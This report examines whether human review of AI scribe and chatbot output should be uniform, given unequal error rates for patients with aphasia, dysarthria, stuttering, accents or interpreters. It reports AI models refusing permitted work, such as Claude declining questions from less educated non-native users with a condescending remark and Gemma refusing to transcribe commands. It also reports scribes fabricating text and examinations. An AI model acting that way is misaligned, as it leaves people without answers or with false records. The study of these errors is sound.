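# Uniform human review and unequal AI error rates across user groups

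## Human review of AI output and the argument against reviewing everyone alike

An AI scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. Suppose a clinic uses one for all its patients and requires the clinician to read every draft, correct any errors and sign it. One patient is a man with aphasia, a disorder caused by damage to the brain's language areas, usually from a stroke or a head injury. Aphasia impairs speaking, understanding, reading and writing, and about 2 million people in the United States live with it, according to *Aphasia*, a guide from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders. This patient speaks in short stretches with long pauses between them. The clinician spends two minutes checking his draft, the same time spent on the draft for the fluent speaker before him.

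Arrangements like this are already common. Medical Economics (2026) reported a survey of 598 British general practitioners in which 40% used AI scribes, on average in 60% of their consultations. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check the notes "every time it is used", and this rule still stood when NHS England edited its page for professionals in May 2026. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists some accents, speakers with English as a second language, and speech disorders among the software's known weak spots. So the health service expects the software to do worse for some patients, but its basic safeguard is the same check for everyone.

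The same situation arises wherever an organisation uses AI on a mixed population. The clinic is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system rather than the company that built it. A "user" is anyone whose speech or writing the system processes, including a patient who never touches the software.

### How a scribe turns speech into a note

Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, divide a scribe into two components. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio and labels who spoke. A note generator, usually a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next), then turns the transcript into a structured note. The note generator works mainly from the transcript, so the recogniser's mistakes pass into the note, and the note generator can add its own.

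OpenAI released the speech recogniser Whisper in 2022 and published its design in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues. The software cuts the audio into 30-second segments and converts each into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. A neural network called the encoder compresses the spectrogram into a set of numbers. A second network, the decoder, produces the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the encoded sound and the text so far.

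OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. The decoder learned which sounds go with which words and which words tend to follow others. Radford and colleagues call it an "audio-conditional language model". The word patterns help when the audio is unclear. If a cough covers the word after "blood" in a consultation, the missing word is probably "pressure".

A speech recogniser can produce fluent words that nobody said. During a pause, or over the hum of a ventilation unit, the sound carries almost no information about the next word. The recogniser's word probabilities then depend mainly on the preceding text and on patterns in the training transcripts, and the most likely continuation may be a complete, grammatical sentence. OpenAI offers roughly this explanation as a hypothesis in the model card for *Whisper*, suggesting that the model mixes predicting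 the next word with transcribing the audio. Its developers trained Whisper to output a special marker when a segment contains no speech, but Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability alone did not reliably identify silent segments. Barański and colleagues found that one later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings without any speech, as cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

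Speech recognisers differ in their tendency to invent text. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, took 187 audio segments for which Whisper had invented text and ran them through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. They found no comparable inventions. A clinic that buys a scribe with a different recogniser may therefore avoid this fault, but the note generator can still introduce false statements because it composes text as well as copying it. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, point out that a scribe selects and rearranges what people said. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the three produced notes that recorded a physical examination for telephone consultations, where none is possible. In one such call, the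 clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, and the note still described the rash under the heading for physical examination.

### Word error rate and hallucination

The usual score for a recogniser is its word error rate (WER). To compute it, someone first makes a careful transcript by hand. This is the reference standard, the record against which the output counts as right or wrong. Suppose the patient said these ten words:

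"I have had no chest pain since the last visit."

And suppose the recogniser produced:

"I have had chest pains since the last week visit."

It dropped "no" (a deletion), changed "pain" to "pains" (a substitution) and added "week" (an insertion). With S, D and I for the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N for the number of words actually spoken,

WER = (S + D + I) / N = (1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 30%.

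All three mistakes count the same, although "pains" is harmless and the missing "no" turns the denial of a symptom into a report of one. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026), a review of 32 studies, lists a similar mistake, "one" in place of "none", among the common errors in radiology dictation. It also cites tests in which Google's and Amazon's recognisers got more than 90% of sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong, usually by leaving them out or garbling them. When a patient answers largely in such sounds, these errors affect a good part of the history.

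In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the word error rate (WER) can understate the danger of transcription errors. They added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations and kept the note-writing model fixed. Mild, steady noise like that in an office or cafeteria raised the WER by only 0.71 percentage points, but the share of notes that an AI judge rated unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. In one transcript, "the last two hours" of intense pain became two days.

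Those are mishearings, in which real speech is transcribed as the wrong words. Hallucination is output with no basis in the source, which in transcription means words that nobody said. Whisper made both errors on one recording in Koenecke and colleagues' study. The speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter." The transcript began "Take the bread and add butter", with two words wrong, and then added an invented sentence, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." When the researchers ran the same audio again some weeks later, the two wrong words were the same, but the invented sentence was now about dipping sticks in egg wash. They used such changes between runs to find hallucinations, because a misheard word is tied to a sound in the recording and tends to recur, while invented text often does not.

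WER measures hallucination poorly. The bread transcript has two substitutions and nine insertions against six spoken words, which gives a WER of 183%, so the hallucination is obvious in a single short clip. Over hours of mostly accurate speech, the nine extra words would barely change the total. For a recording with no speech, N is zero and WER is undefined.

A misheard word often looks odd, so the clinician checking the draft can work out the original. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", where the speaker clearly meant "violins". But an invented sentence reads normally, so the clinician can catch it only by remembering the visit or going back to the recording. Invented text was also more common in Whisper's transcripts of recordings with long silences, which are typical of aphasia.

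### Forms and purposes of review

Deployers have four main ways to arrange human checking. They can have someone review every output, as the clinic does. They can also review a random sample, only outputs flagged by some warning sign as doubtful, or only outputs that a user complains about. Patients in England can prompt this last kind of review through their legal right to have inaccurate records corrected. Relying on complaints suits the man with aphasia poorly, because his aphasia makes his note more likely to be wrong and can also make it harder for him to read and dispute it.

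*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies oversight differently, by the human's role. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" looks at aggregate performance. It notes that a human cannot approve every step of an agent's long task. Checking every note from a scribe is possible but takes time. Jaiswal and colleagues describe Indian government hospitals where a clinician sees more than 200 outpatients a day for about two minutes each. One minute of checking per note would add over three hours to that day.

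The review budget is the number of outputs or hours of work that reviewers can handle in a given period, and it is usually small relative to the volume of output. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), a study of software that screens job applicants, treats human review as the binding constraint because a compliance team can look at only a small fraction of the decisions.

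Three rates describe what a given scheme achieves for a group of users. The review rate is the share of the group's outputs that a human reviews. The catch rate is the share of errors in those reviewed outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. The residual error rate is the share of the group's outputs that are still wrong after review. If reviewers choose outputs at random, each wrong output contains one error, and corrections introduce no new mistakes, then

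residual error rate = original error rate × (1 − review rate × catch rate).

If 100 of 1,000 notes are wrong and reviewers read half of the notes, they see about 50 of the wrong ones. With a catch rate of 60%, they fix 30, which leaves 70 wrong notes, a residual error rate of 7%. Reading all 1,000 at the same catch rate would leave 40. Even checking every note leaves errors unless the reviewers catch all of them.

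Review can measure errors as well as correct them, but the two purposes require choosing outputs differently. Reviewers can correct the most errors by checking the outputs where errors are likely. To learn how often the system is wrong, and for whom, they need a representative sample of all outputs, including those that seem fine. A team that reviews only flagged notes may correct many errors and still not know what it is missing in the rest.

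NHS England asks clinicians to approve each output before anyone acts on it, and asks organisations to audit their documentation continually. These two checks can conflict, because NHS England also allows a clinic to delete the audio and transcript once the clinician has signed the summary, unless it needs them for monitoring. Deletion protects privacy, but it also removes the only thing an auditor could later check the note against.

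Measuring error also requires a standard, and the choice of standard affects the result. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own software for advance approval of medical treatment, used human reviewers' decisions as the reference standard. The evaluators counted each disagreement as an error by the software, even if the reviewer was wrong, then subtracted one group's error rate from another's. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of the notes they audited. When they relaxed the instruction to the AI models that checked suspected errors, the share confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

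### The case for uniform review, and the argument against it

Uniform review is human checking in which every output has the same chance of review and gets the same effort, whoever the user is. A clinic that checks every note, or a random tenth of them, meets this definition if each checked note gets equal care. A manager can state the rule in a sentence, and staff can follow it without knowing anything about error patterns. Compliance is easy to audit because an auditor only has to look for a signature on each note. The clinic doesn't need to list patients with speech disorders or work out which drafts are risky. Uniform review also looks impartial, since no patient gets a worse check than another and staff don't have to explain to a patient why their record drew extra attention. Fox and colleagues describe the usual reassurance about scribes, which is that a clinician signs every note.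 Every patient gets that same reassurance.

The alternative is risk-stratified review, in which reviewers look more often or more closely at outputs that are more likely to be wrong, or whose errors would do more harm. It depends on a risk signal, which is anything known before review that helps predict an error. The signal might be the model's confidence, the length of the pauses in a recording, or the group a user belongs to. NHS England already does this in a small way by suggesting additional checks, by someone who knows the language, for consultations that a scribe has translated.

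The argument for going further has five premises.

1. Errors concentrate on some groups. Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective*, make this claim about medical scribes, naming patients with speech disorders and psychiatric illnesses.
2. Identical review leaves those groups with more uncorrected errors. If everyone gets the same review rate and the same effort, the people who started with more errors end with more.
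3. Reviewers can direct their effort to likelier errors, because some risk signal separates doubtful outputs from sound ones well enough to be worth using.
4. Deployers can find out where the errors are. It is not enough that a university laboratory could; the clinic or the council has to be able to, with the data and staff it has.
5. Directing review this way is fair to the users who get less of it, and lawful.

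The conclusion is that a deployer with a limited review budget should move part of it from outputs that are probably right to outputs that are more likely to be wrong.

Someone could accept that uniform review leaves the man with aphasia worse off and still reject this conclusion. The clinic might switch off the scribe for his visits and have the clinician write the note, which NHS England permits where professional judgement favours it. It might also buy a better speech recogniser or pay for more checking of every patient's notes. The argument is strongest when the clinic has none of these options and its budget is fixed, but then each extra minute spent on his draft leaves less time for someone else's.

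## How speech recognition errors differ between groups of speakers

The argument for unequal review begins with the claim that errors concentrate on some groups of people. This is true of speech recognisers, but the difference between groups can be half a percentage point or more than fifty, depending on the speakers, the recogniser and what the researchers count as an error. The difference doesn't by itself show which features of the speech cause it.

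### Whisper and aphasia in 2023

Koenecke and colleagues ran the *Careless Whisper* experiment in 2023. OpenAI has changed Whisper since then, so the rates are out of date, but later researchers used the same method, and the study shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a difference between groups.

The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people with aphasia, and a control group without speech impairments, talk about their lives, retell fairy tales and describe pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of speech by 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the controls. They ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They then used a program to find segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said,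 and checked those by hand.

The researchers confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, 92 from speakers with aphasia (1.7% of their segments) and 95 from controls (1.2%). The two runs together produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of them harmful. Some of the harmful transcripts added violence, sexual content or stereotypes. Others added false names, relationships or illnesses, or phrases like "Thank you for watching!" When a speaker described insisting that nothing was wrong one morning while his wife called the doctor, Whisper added two sentences about somebody's handicap.

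The count is probably too low. The program missed any invented sentence that Whisper produced in both runs, because the two transcripts agreed. It also missed invented text that replaced real words without making the transcript longer. The researchers left out text in other languages because they would have needed more resources to work out whether anyone had spoken it. The comparison between the groups holds only if the missed cases were equally common in both, and the study has no evidence on that.

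In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments, and only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. They attribute the drop to an update to Whisper in late November. Because the hallucinations were partly random, some segments would have produced none by chance. Chance explains little of the drop, though, since segments that produced a hallucination in one of the spring runs had also produced one in the other about 80% of the time.

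How solid is the difference between 1.7% and 1.2%? The paper gives p = 0.019, which means that if the two groups really had the same rate, a gap at least this wide would turn up about 2% of the time. That figure matches a standard test that treats all 13,140 segments as independent. They aren't independent, because each person contributed about 30 of them, with the same voice and the same habits of pausing, and the paper reports no allowance for this. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

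1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of segments per person and ρ measures how much one person's segments resemble each other in whether they fail. With m = 30 and a ρ of only 0.02, the variance rises by 58% and p goes from 0.019 to about 0.06. Nobody outside the study knows the real ρ, but it would not have to be large to make the result inconclusive.

The researchers also compared segments from speakers of similar age, gender, race and education, and found rates of 1.8% and 1.1%. This makes it less likely that some other difference between the groups caused the gap, but it doesn't account for the same speakers appearing in more than one segment.

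### Aphasia, or something that comes with it

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses in a recording cause Whisper to invent text, which might happen whoever is speaking. On average, 41% of the length of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for controls. The possible link to pauses matters for review because a clinic can measure them without knowing anyone's diagnosis.

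To separate the two explanations, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of a hallucination while the others stay fixed. A larger share of non-vocal time and a larger number of words both raised the odds. Aphasia had a coefficient of 0.368 with a standard error of 0.204, which gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

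It is tempting to conclude that pauses explain the whole difference, but the numbers don't show this. A coefficient of 0.368 means that aphasia multiplies the odds of a hallucination by e^0.368, or 1.44. Before any adjustment, the odds for speakers with aphasia were 1.42 times those for controls. So the estimate has hardly moved. (The comparison is rough, because the regression covers only the 10,830 segments with information about the speaker.)

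The original gap remains after adjustment because two of the adjustments nearly cancel. In this model, going from 15% to 41% non-vocal time multiplies the odds by about 1.28. But speakers with aphasia also said fewer words per segment, 12 on average against 16, and four fewer words multiply the odds by about 0.80. The product is 1.02, so longer pauses and shorter utterances together explain almost none of the gap. The regression mainly adds uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the effect of aphasia runs from no effect to slightly more than a doubling of the odds.

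Aphasia remained a significant predictor in further regressions on matched segments, including a set matched on speaking rate and the share of non-vocal time. Unfinished words or unusual word order may also cause recognition errors, but the study did not measure either.

Pauses are also a weak clue to which transcripts contain hallucinations. Among speakers with aphasia, segments with hallucinations were 42.4% non-vocal on average, and segments without them were 40.6%. For controls, the figures were 16.2% and 15.4%. The non-vocal share differs far more between speakers with and without aphasia than between segments with and without hallucinations.

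In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026), Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues tested two of the smaller Whisper models on 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa, such as a request to turn off the bedroom light. The average word error rate was about 32% for people with dementia and 12% for people with normal cognition. The analysis accounted for repeated recordings from the same speaker, so the statistical evidence for this gap is stronger than for the aphasia gap. The gap is also far larger, although it includes all word errors and not only invented text.

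In these recordings, errors were more common when speakers made fewer pauses, spoke quietly or had an unsteady voice. Cohn and colleagues suggest that the task may explain the link with pauses, because speakers have to pause after the wake word "Alexa", and people with dementia may have paused less there. A clinic that relied on the aphasia study and sent recordings with long pauses to a reviewer would pick the wrong recordings here.

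The diagnosis isn't a reliable guide to who needs extra checking either. People with mild cognitive impairment, an early and less severe decline, had a WER of about 14%, which Cohn and colleagues could not distinguish from the 12% for people with normal cognition. Extra checking for everyone with "cognitive impairment" would use part of the review budget on people whose commands the recogniser handled about as well as those of unimpaired speakers.

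### Nine recognisers in 2026

Unlike Whisper, many newer recognisers pass the encoded sound to a large language model. Because that model learned mostly from standard English text, it might be expected to "correct" people who speak differently, which would widen the differences in error rates between groups.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether nine speech recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. One, Wav2Vec2, has no language model and turns sound directly into letters. Three are Whisper models of different sizes, which learned word patterns from transcripts. The other five use a large language model as the decoder. The researchers ran all nine on two collections of read English. In Fair-Speech, US speakers read the same set of sentences, so a group can't have more errors merely because its members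 chose harder words. In Common Voice, volunteers read varied sentences and report their own accents.

All nine recognisers had a higher word error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group, and for eight of them the difference from White speakers was statistically clear. As a class, recognisers with language-model decoders did not widen this gap. Ginjala and colleagues calculated the ratio of error rates between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups. Among the reasonably accurate recognisers, IBM's Granite-Speech-8B, which uses a language-model decoder, had the smallest ratio.

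Whisper-large-v3, the largest Whisper model, had an insertion rate of 0.96% on US-accented speech, meaning it added about one word for every hundred spoken. On Indian-accented speech, its rate was 9.62%. None of the five language-model recognisers exceeded 3.1% on the same recordings.

Whisper-large-v3 inserted 495 words into its transcripts of 511 Indian-accented recordings. Of these, 43% belonged to loops in which it repeated a phrase over and over, and 48% were small grammatical words. Only about 9% changed the meaning, as when advice to "grow sea monkeys" became advice to "go and see what happens".

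The loops make the average hard to interpret. The 95% interval for Whisper-large-v3's WER on Indian accents runs from 9.5% to 43.5%, because a few disastrous transcripts can shift the average. The model's rate of substituted words was 8.3%, lower than that of the two smaller Whisper models. It may therefore transcribe most Indian-accented speakers better than those models do, but fail completely on a few recordings. The average doesn't distinguish this pattern from slightly worse transcription for everyone with that accent, and the two would call for different kinds of checking.

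A deployer who checks only the overall WER could easily miss that an upgrade has increased errors for one group. Between Whisper-medium and Whisper-large-v3, the overall WER on Common Voice fell from 12.6% to 11.0%, while the WER for Indian accents rose from 13.2% to 19.0%, though a handful of recordings may account for that rise.

Ginjala and colleagues also inserted blocks of silence into the recordings, which bears on the pauses in aphasia. When the added silence came to a quarter of a recording's length, the smallest Whisper model made about four times as many errors on African accents, while its errors on Canadian accents barely changed. The ratio between the worst-served and best-served accents went from 3.2 to 15. With longer silences most of this effect disappeared. (There were only 51 African-accented recordings, so the exact figures deserve little weight.)

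When the researchers added silence equal to 75% of a recording's length, Whisper-large-v3's word error rate fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for English speakers from England. Silence hardly affected Qwen3-ASR and Canary, two of the language-model designs. Which speakers silence affects therefore depends on the model and even on the length of the silence, so a deployer can't assume that two products will transcribe the same accents badly.

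Newer recognisers can still hallucinate despite their low insertion rates, and the problem isn't limited to Whisper. *HALAS* (2026), a collection of hallucinations that human annotators marked in the output of several modern recognisers, reports them in every system tested, in 21.4% to 43.8% of recordings. The audio was very difficult, so those rates are a poor guide to ordinary speech. Koenecke and colleagues thought in 2024 that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but they had tested other companies' services only on segments where Whisper had already failed, and another recogniser may fail on different ones.

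### Absolute gap, ratio and level

There are two common ways to compare the error rates of two groups. The absolute gap is one rate minus the other, in percentage points. The ratio is one rate divided by the other. These can point in opposite directions, and both can favour a recogniser that is worse for everybody. The Fair-Speech results of Ginjala and colleagues for White and Black speakers show how:

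| Recogniser | WER, White speakers | WER, Black speakers | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Suppose a clinic has to choose between Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Every ethnic group in the data had fewer errors with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. For Black speakers, it made about 85 word errors per thousand words, the lowest rate of all nine recognisers, compared with about 102 for Whisper-large-v3. Whisper-large-v3 is still fairer by either measure, with a much smaller gap and a smaller ratio. The ratio for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B is high because its error rate for White speakers is so low.

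Ginjala and colleagues write that this model combines the lowest error rate for Black speakers with the highest relative gap, although in their own table the smaller Qwen3 model has a higher ratio. They are still right to advise reporting both absolute rates and relative disparities. Wav2Vec2 also shows why both are needed, because its ratio is about as low as Granite's but its error rate for Black speakers is above 40%.

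The size of the gap also depends on which groups are compared. Whisper-large-v3 had nearly equal error rates for Black and White speakers, but its WER for Asian speakers was only 3.3%, about a third of the rate for Black speakers. WER was 8.2% for people whose first language is English and 3.8% for people whose first language is Mandarin, the opposite of what one might expect. Ginjala and colleagues attribute this to the sample, in which the native English speakers were disproportionately Black or Native American. A clinic that relied on such figures to group its patients by first language would misunderstand the source of its errors.

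Over time, the gap between two groups' error rates can shrink much faster than their ratio. In *J-j-j-just Stutter* (2025), Sridhar and Wu ran two generations of Whisper on three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. They adapted the method of comparing two runs and checked the suspicious transcripts by hand. Whisper-large-v2 hallucinated on 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones, and Whisper-large-v3 on 2.9% and 0.9%. The gap fell from almost 11 percentage points to 2, a large practical improvement for people who stutter, while the ratio fell only from about 4 to about 3.

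Even that change in the ratio is uncertain, because the newer model hallucinated on only five fluent clips. If it had hallucinated on eight, the ratio would have been about 2. Ratios are unstable when the better-served group has very few errors, which is likely to happen more often as recognisers improve.

The level therefore has to come first, because it is what a patient experiences. The gap comes next and gives the number of extra errors in the worse-served group. The ratio shows how much more likely an error is in one group's output than in the other's, which a deployer would need to know before moving review from one group to the other.

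### Stuttering and dysarthria

Speech impairments usually cause more recognition errors than accents do. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) tested four recognisers on eight collections of speech. The average word error rate was between 6% and 11% across the accented recordings and between 86% and 258% across the impaired recordings.

The second range is less informative than it looks because one collection dominates the average. That collection consists of very short recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate, on which one recogniser invented so many words that its error rate reached 668%. On a collection of adults with dysarthria, the same four systems had error rates between 26% and 32%. Dysarthria is a group of disorders in which nervous system damage impairs control of the speech muscles, so a person may know exactly what to say but pronounce it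 indistinctly.

Error rates also vary widely among speakers with dysarthria, which an average doesn't show. In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, sent 732 recordings from eight speakers to eight commercial services, including AssemblyAI, two from Deepgram, and models from OpenAI and Google. For mild dysarthria, the word error rate ranged from 0.9% to 7.6%, close to what such services achieve on typical speech. For moderate dysarthria, it was between 18% and 32%. For severe dysarthria, it exceeded 51% on every service and reached 69% on the worst.

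A recorded diagnosis of dysarthria is a poor guide to how well a scribe will transcribe a patient. A diagnosis of severe dysarthria is only slightly better, because the average error rate across services ranged from 49% to 78% among the four speakers with severe cases. Alsayegh and Masood treat their figures as descriptive because the analysis included only eight speakers and no control group. Still, sampling error is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the fifty percentage points between mild and severe cases.

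For speakers with moderate dysarthria, Deepgram's medical version had a slightly higher word error rate than its general version (23.8% against 21.8%). Alsayegh and Masood suggest that a medical vocabulary helps with terminology but not with unclear pronunciation.

Changing a model's instructions can reduce some of the errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes produced text in another language when given severely dysarthric English speech. Instructing it to transcribe the English speech word for word lowered its word error rate on severe dysarthria from 60% to 53%. Google's Gemini models switched to other languages less often, and the same instructions did not consistently improve their results.

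More detailed instructions can make a model refuse to transcribe speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-12B, one of the newer models tested, refused 2.4% of recordings without clinical information about the speaker and about 24% with it. With that information, it refused 52% of short utterances such as commands to a digital assistant. The model treated the recorded words as an order addressed to it and declined to carry it out. A deployer that described a patient's impairment to this model to improve the transcript could therefore get no transcript at all.

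Stuttering also makes it harder to decide what the correct transcript should be. If someone says "I I want to go", a verbatim transcript keeps the repetition and an intended transcript removes it. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored eleven recognisers against both kinds of transcript on recordings of people who stutter. NVIDIA's Canary had the lowest WER on intended speech, at 13.9%, but its WER on verbatim speech was 22.0%. Another NVIDIA model, which relies more directly on the sound, had the lowest WER on verbatim speech, at 17.2%, and came fifth on intended speech, at 27.4%.

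A speech therapist would want a transcript to include repetitions, but a doctor writing up a stomach complaint normally would not. For fluent speakers, reference transcripts with and without repetitions are nearly identical, so the choice between them mostly affects the scores of people who stutter. With Canary, the choice changes their error rate by eight points and their gap from fluent speakers by nearly as much. Toyin and colleagues found that researchers often report a WER without specifying which kind of reference they used, so two studies of the same recogniser can reach different conclusions about how unfair it is even if neither contains a mistake.

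*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Aphasia* (Kollapally and Akes, 2025) reported that Whisper had the lowest median word error rate of four recognisers, about 21%, after further training on recordings from a clinical archive. The test set was 21 minutes long and had no control speakers, so the study does not measure the difference in error rates between speakers with and without aphasia.

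### Visits with an interpreter

A patient can also be served worse because of how the visit is conducted, even if the recogniser transcribes the patient's speech accurately. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, studied visits in which a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician talk through an interpreter. They wrote five scenarios containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students acted out the scenarios, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes.

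One scribe carried 11 of the 20 errors into its note and the other carried 12. In one scenario the patient said in Spanish, "I do not hear that well", and mentioned ringing in one ear. The interpreter left out the hearing loss, and the first scribe's note recorded the ringing "with no other hearing problems".

Most of the errors the scribes carried over were in interpreting what patients said. One scribe carried over eight of these ten mistakes and the other carried over all ten, compared with three and two of the ten mistakes in interpreting what the clinician said. Rabotin and colleagues could not tell whether the scribes failed to transcribe the Spanish or transcribed it and then relied on the English version. Their count also depends on a judgment about whether to include false denials, such as the one about hearing. Without these, the totals drop from 11 and 12 to 9 and 11.

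For the patient's words, the scribes may be no worse than handwritten notes, because a clinician who speaks no Spanish would also record the interpreter's version. In two cases, the first scribe recovered details from the original Spanish that the interpreter had dropped: "wheezing" and a "yellow crust" on a rash. Errors in the clinician's own words are harder to excuse, because clinicians know what they said.

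These errors differ from the usual case, in which a recogniser mishears an unusual voice, because the note would be wrong even if the English half of the transcript had a word error rate (WER) of zero. A clinic that used WER to look for badly served patients would not find them.

### From benchmarks to live use

A gap between groups on one benchmark may not appear on another. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a word error rate of 6.8% for men and 3.1% for women on Fair-Speech, but 8.0% for both on Common Voice. Both benchmarks contain recordings of people reading English sentences aloud, and they differ from each other far less than either differs from a medical visit.

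Recognition is usually worse when speech is noisy or spontaneous. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports that two models had low hallucination rates on VoxPopuli, a set of recordings from the European Parliament, but rates of up to 20% on CallHome, a set of noisier telephone conversations. Ginjala and colleagues add that the training data for their language-model recognisers may have included some of the test sentences, since Common Voice draws on Wikipedia. They think this is unlikely to explain their main results, but recognisers would not have this advantage with patients' own speech.

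Benchmarks also tend to leave out the people and utterances that cause the most difficulty. Cohn and colleagues excluded four people with severe cognitive impairment who had struggled to read the commands. Alsayegh and Masood dropped every recording of fewer than three words, which was reasonable for a study of connected speech. But in a consultation, "yes", "no" and "stop" can be the most important things a patient says, and someone with severe dysarthria may rely on single words like these.

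Other features of benchmarks exaggerate the errors. Sridhar and Wu found a WER of 23% even for fluent speakers and attributed it to their three-second clips, which give the recogniser little context. A real visit provides more context, and the clinician may also repeat an answer back, as in "so, no chest pain?", which gives the scribe a second chance at a word it missed. No general rule predicts how these effects combine, and the result may differ between groups. A fluent speaker with an accent might gain a lot from a longer recording, while for the man with aphasia the extra length might mostly be longer pauses.

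Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, that speech researchers measure the wrong things, and that a group's presence in a collection of recordings doesn't mean the system serves that group well. With scribes, for example, the benchmarks score the transcript rather than the note the clinician signs. The note generator may leave out a misheard word because it is irrelevant to the patient's problem, or base a false diagnosis on that word. None of the benchmark studies checked how its errors affected the notes. To learn how well the scribe serves the man with aphasia, someone would have to compare his finished notes with recordings of his visits, and do the same for patients who speak fluently.

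## How language model errors differ with a user's language and dialect

A patient who types a question into a clinic's chat assistant avoids the speech recognition errors caused by pauses, accents or unclear consonants, but the language model can still give some people worse answers than others. Suppose three patients ask whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. One writes in Hindi, another writes in Singaporean English, and the third writes in standard English but mentions before she asks that she left school at 14.

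The model receives a different kind of input in each of these cases, though researchers often discuss them as one problem. The Hindi speaker writes in another language, the Singaporean English speaker words the same language differently, and the woman who mentions her schooling keeps the same wording but adds a fact about herself. The evidence for worse answers is strongest for the Hindi speaker, suggests a smaller drop in quality for Singaporean English, and varies a lot between models for the woman.

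Researchers usually produce this evidence by rewording or translating questions with known answers and checking whether the model's accuracy changes. This method keeps the content of the questions the same, but the rewritten questions may not resemble what people type. Very little of the evidence comes from comparing the answers that real users received.

### What users say about themselves

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answered multiple-choice questions worse when a short biography of the user came first. The biographies varied in education, country of origin and whether the person was a native English speaker. The study used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions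 from SciQ.

All three models got significantly fewer TruthfulQA questions right for less educated people and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On the science questions, Claude also did worse for less educated people, but GPT-4's drops were small enough to be chance. Foreign origin alone didn't consistently lower accuracy. Among highly educated people, Claude did worse for Iranians but better for Chinese users than with no biography, and country made almost no difference to GPT-4's or Llama's accuracy.

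Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In one refusal it wrote that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than anyone else. A reviewer who checks answers for false statements finds nothing to correct in a refusal, even though the patient has gone without an answer.

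These models are now old, and no real users took part. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such biographies can be caricatures. Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question, but a model may still receive a biography that the user never typed, because some assistants remember facts from earlier conversations and a clinic could easily set up its software to attach a patient's details to every question.

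### Questions reworded in another dialect

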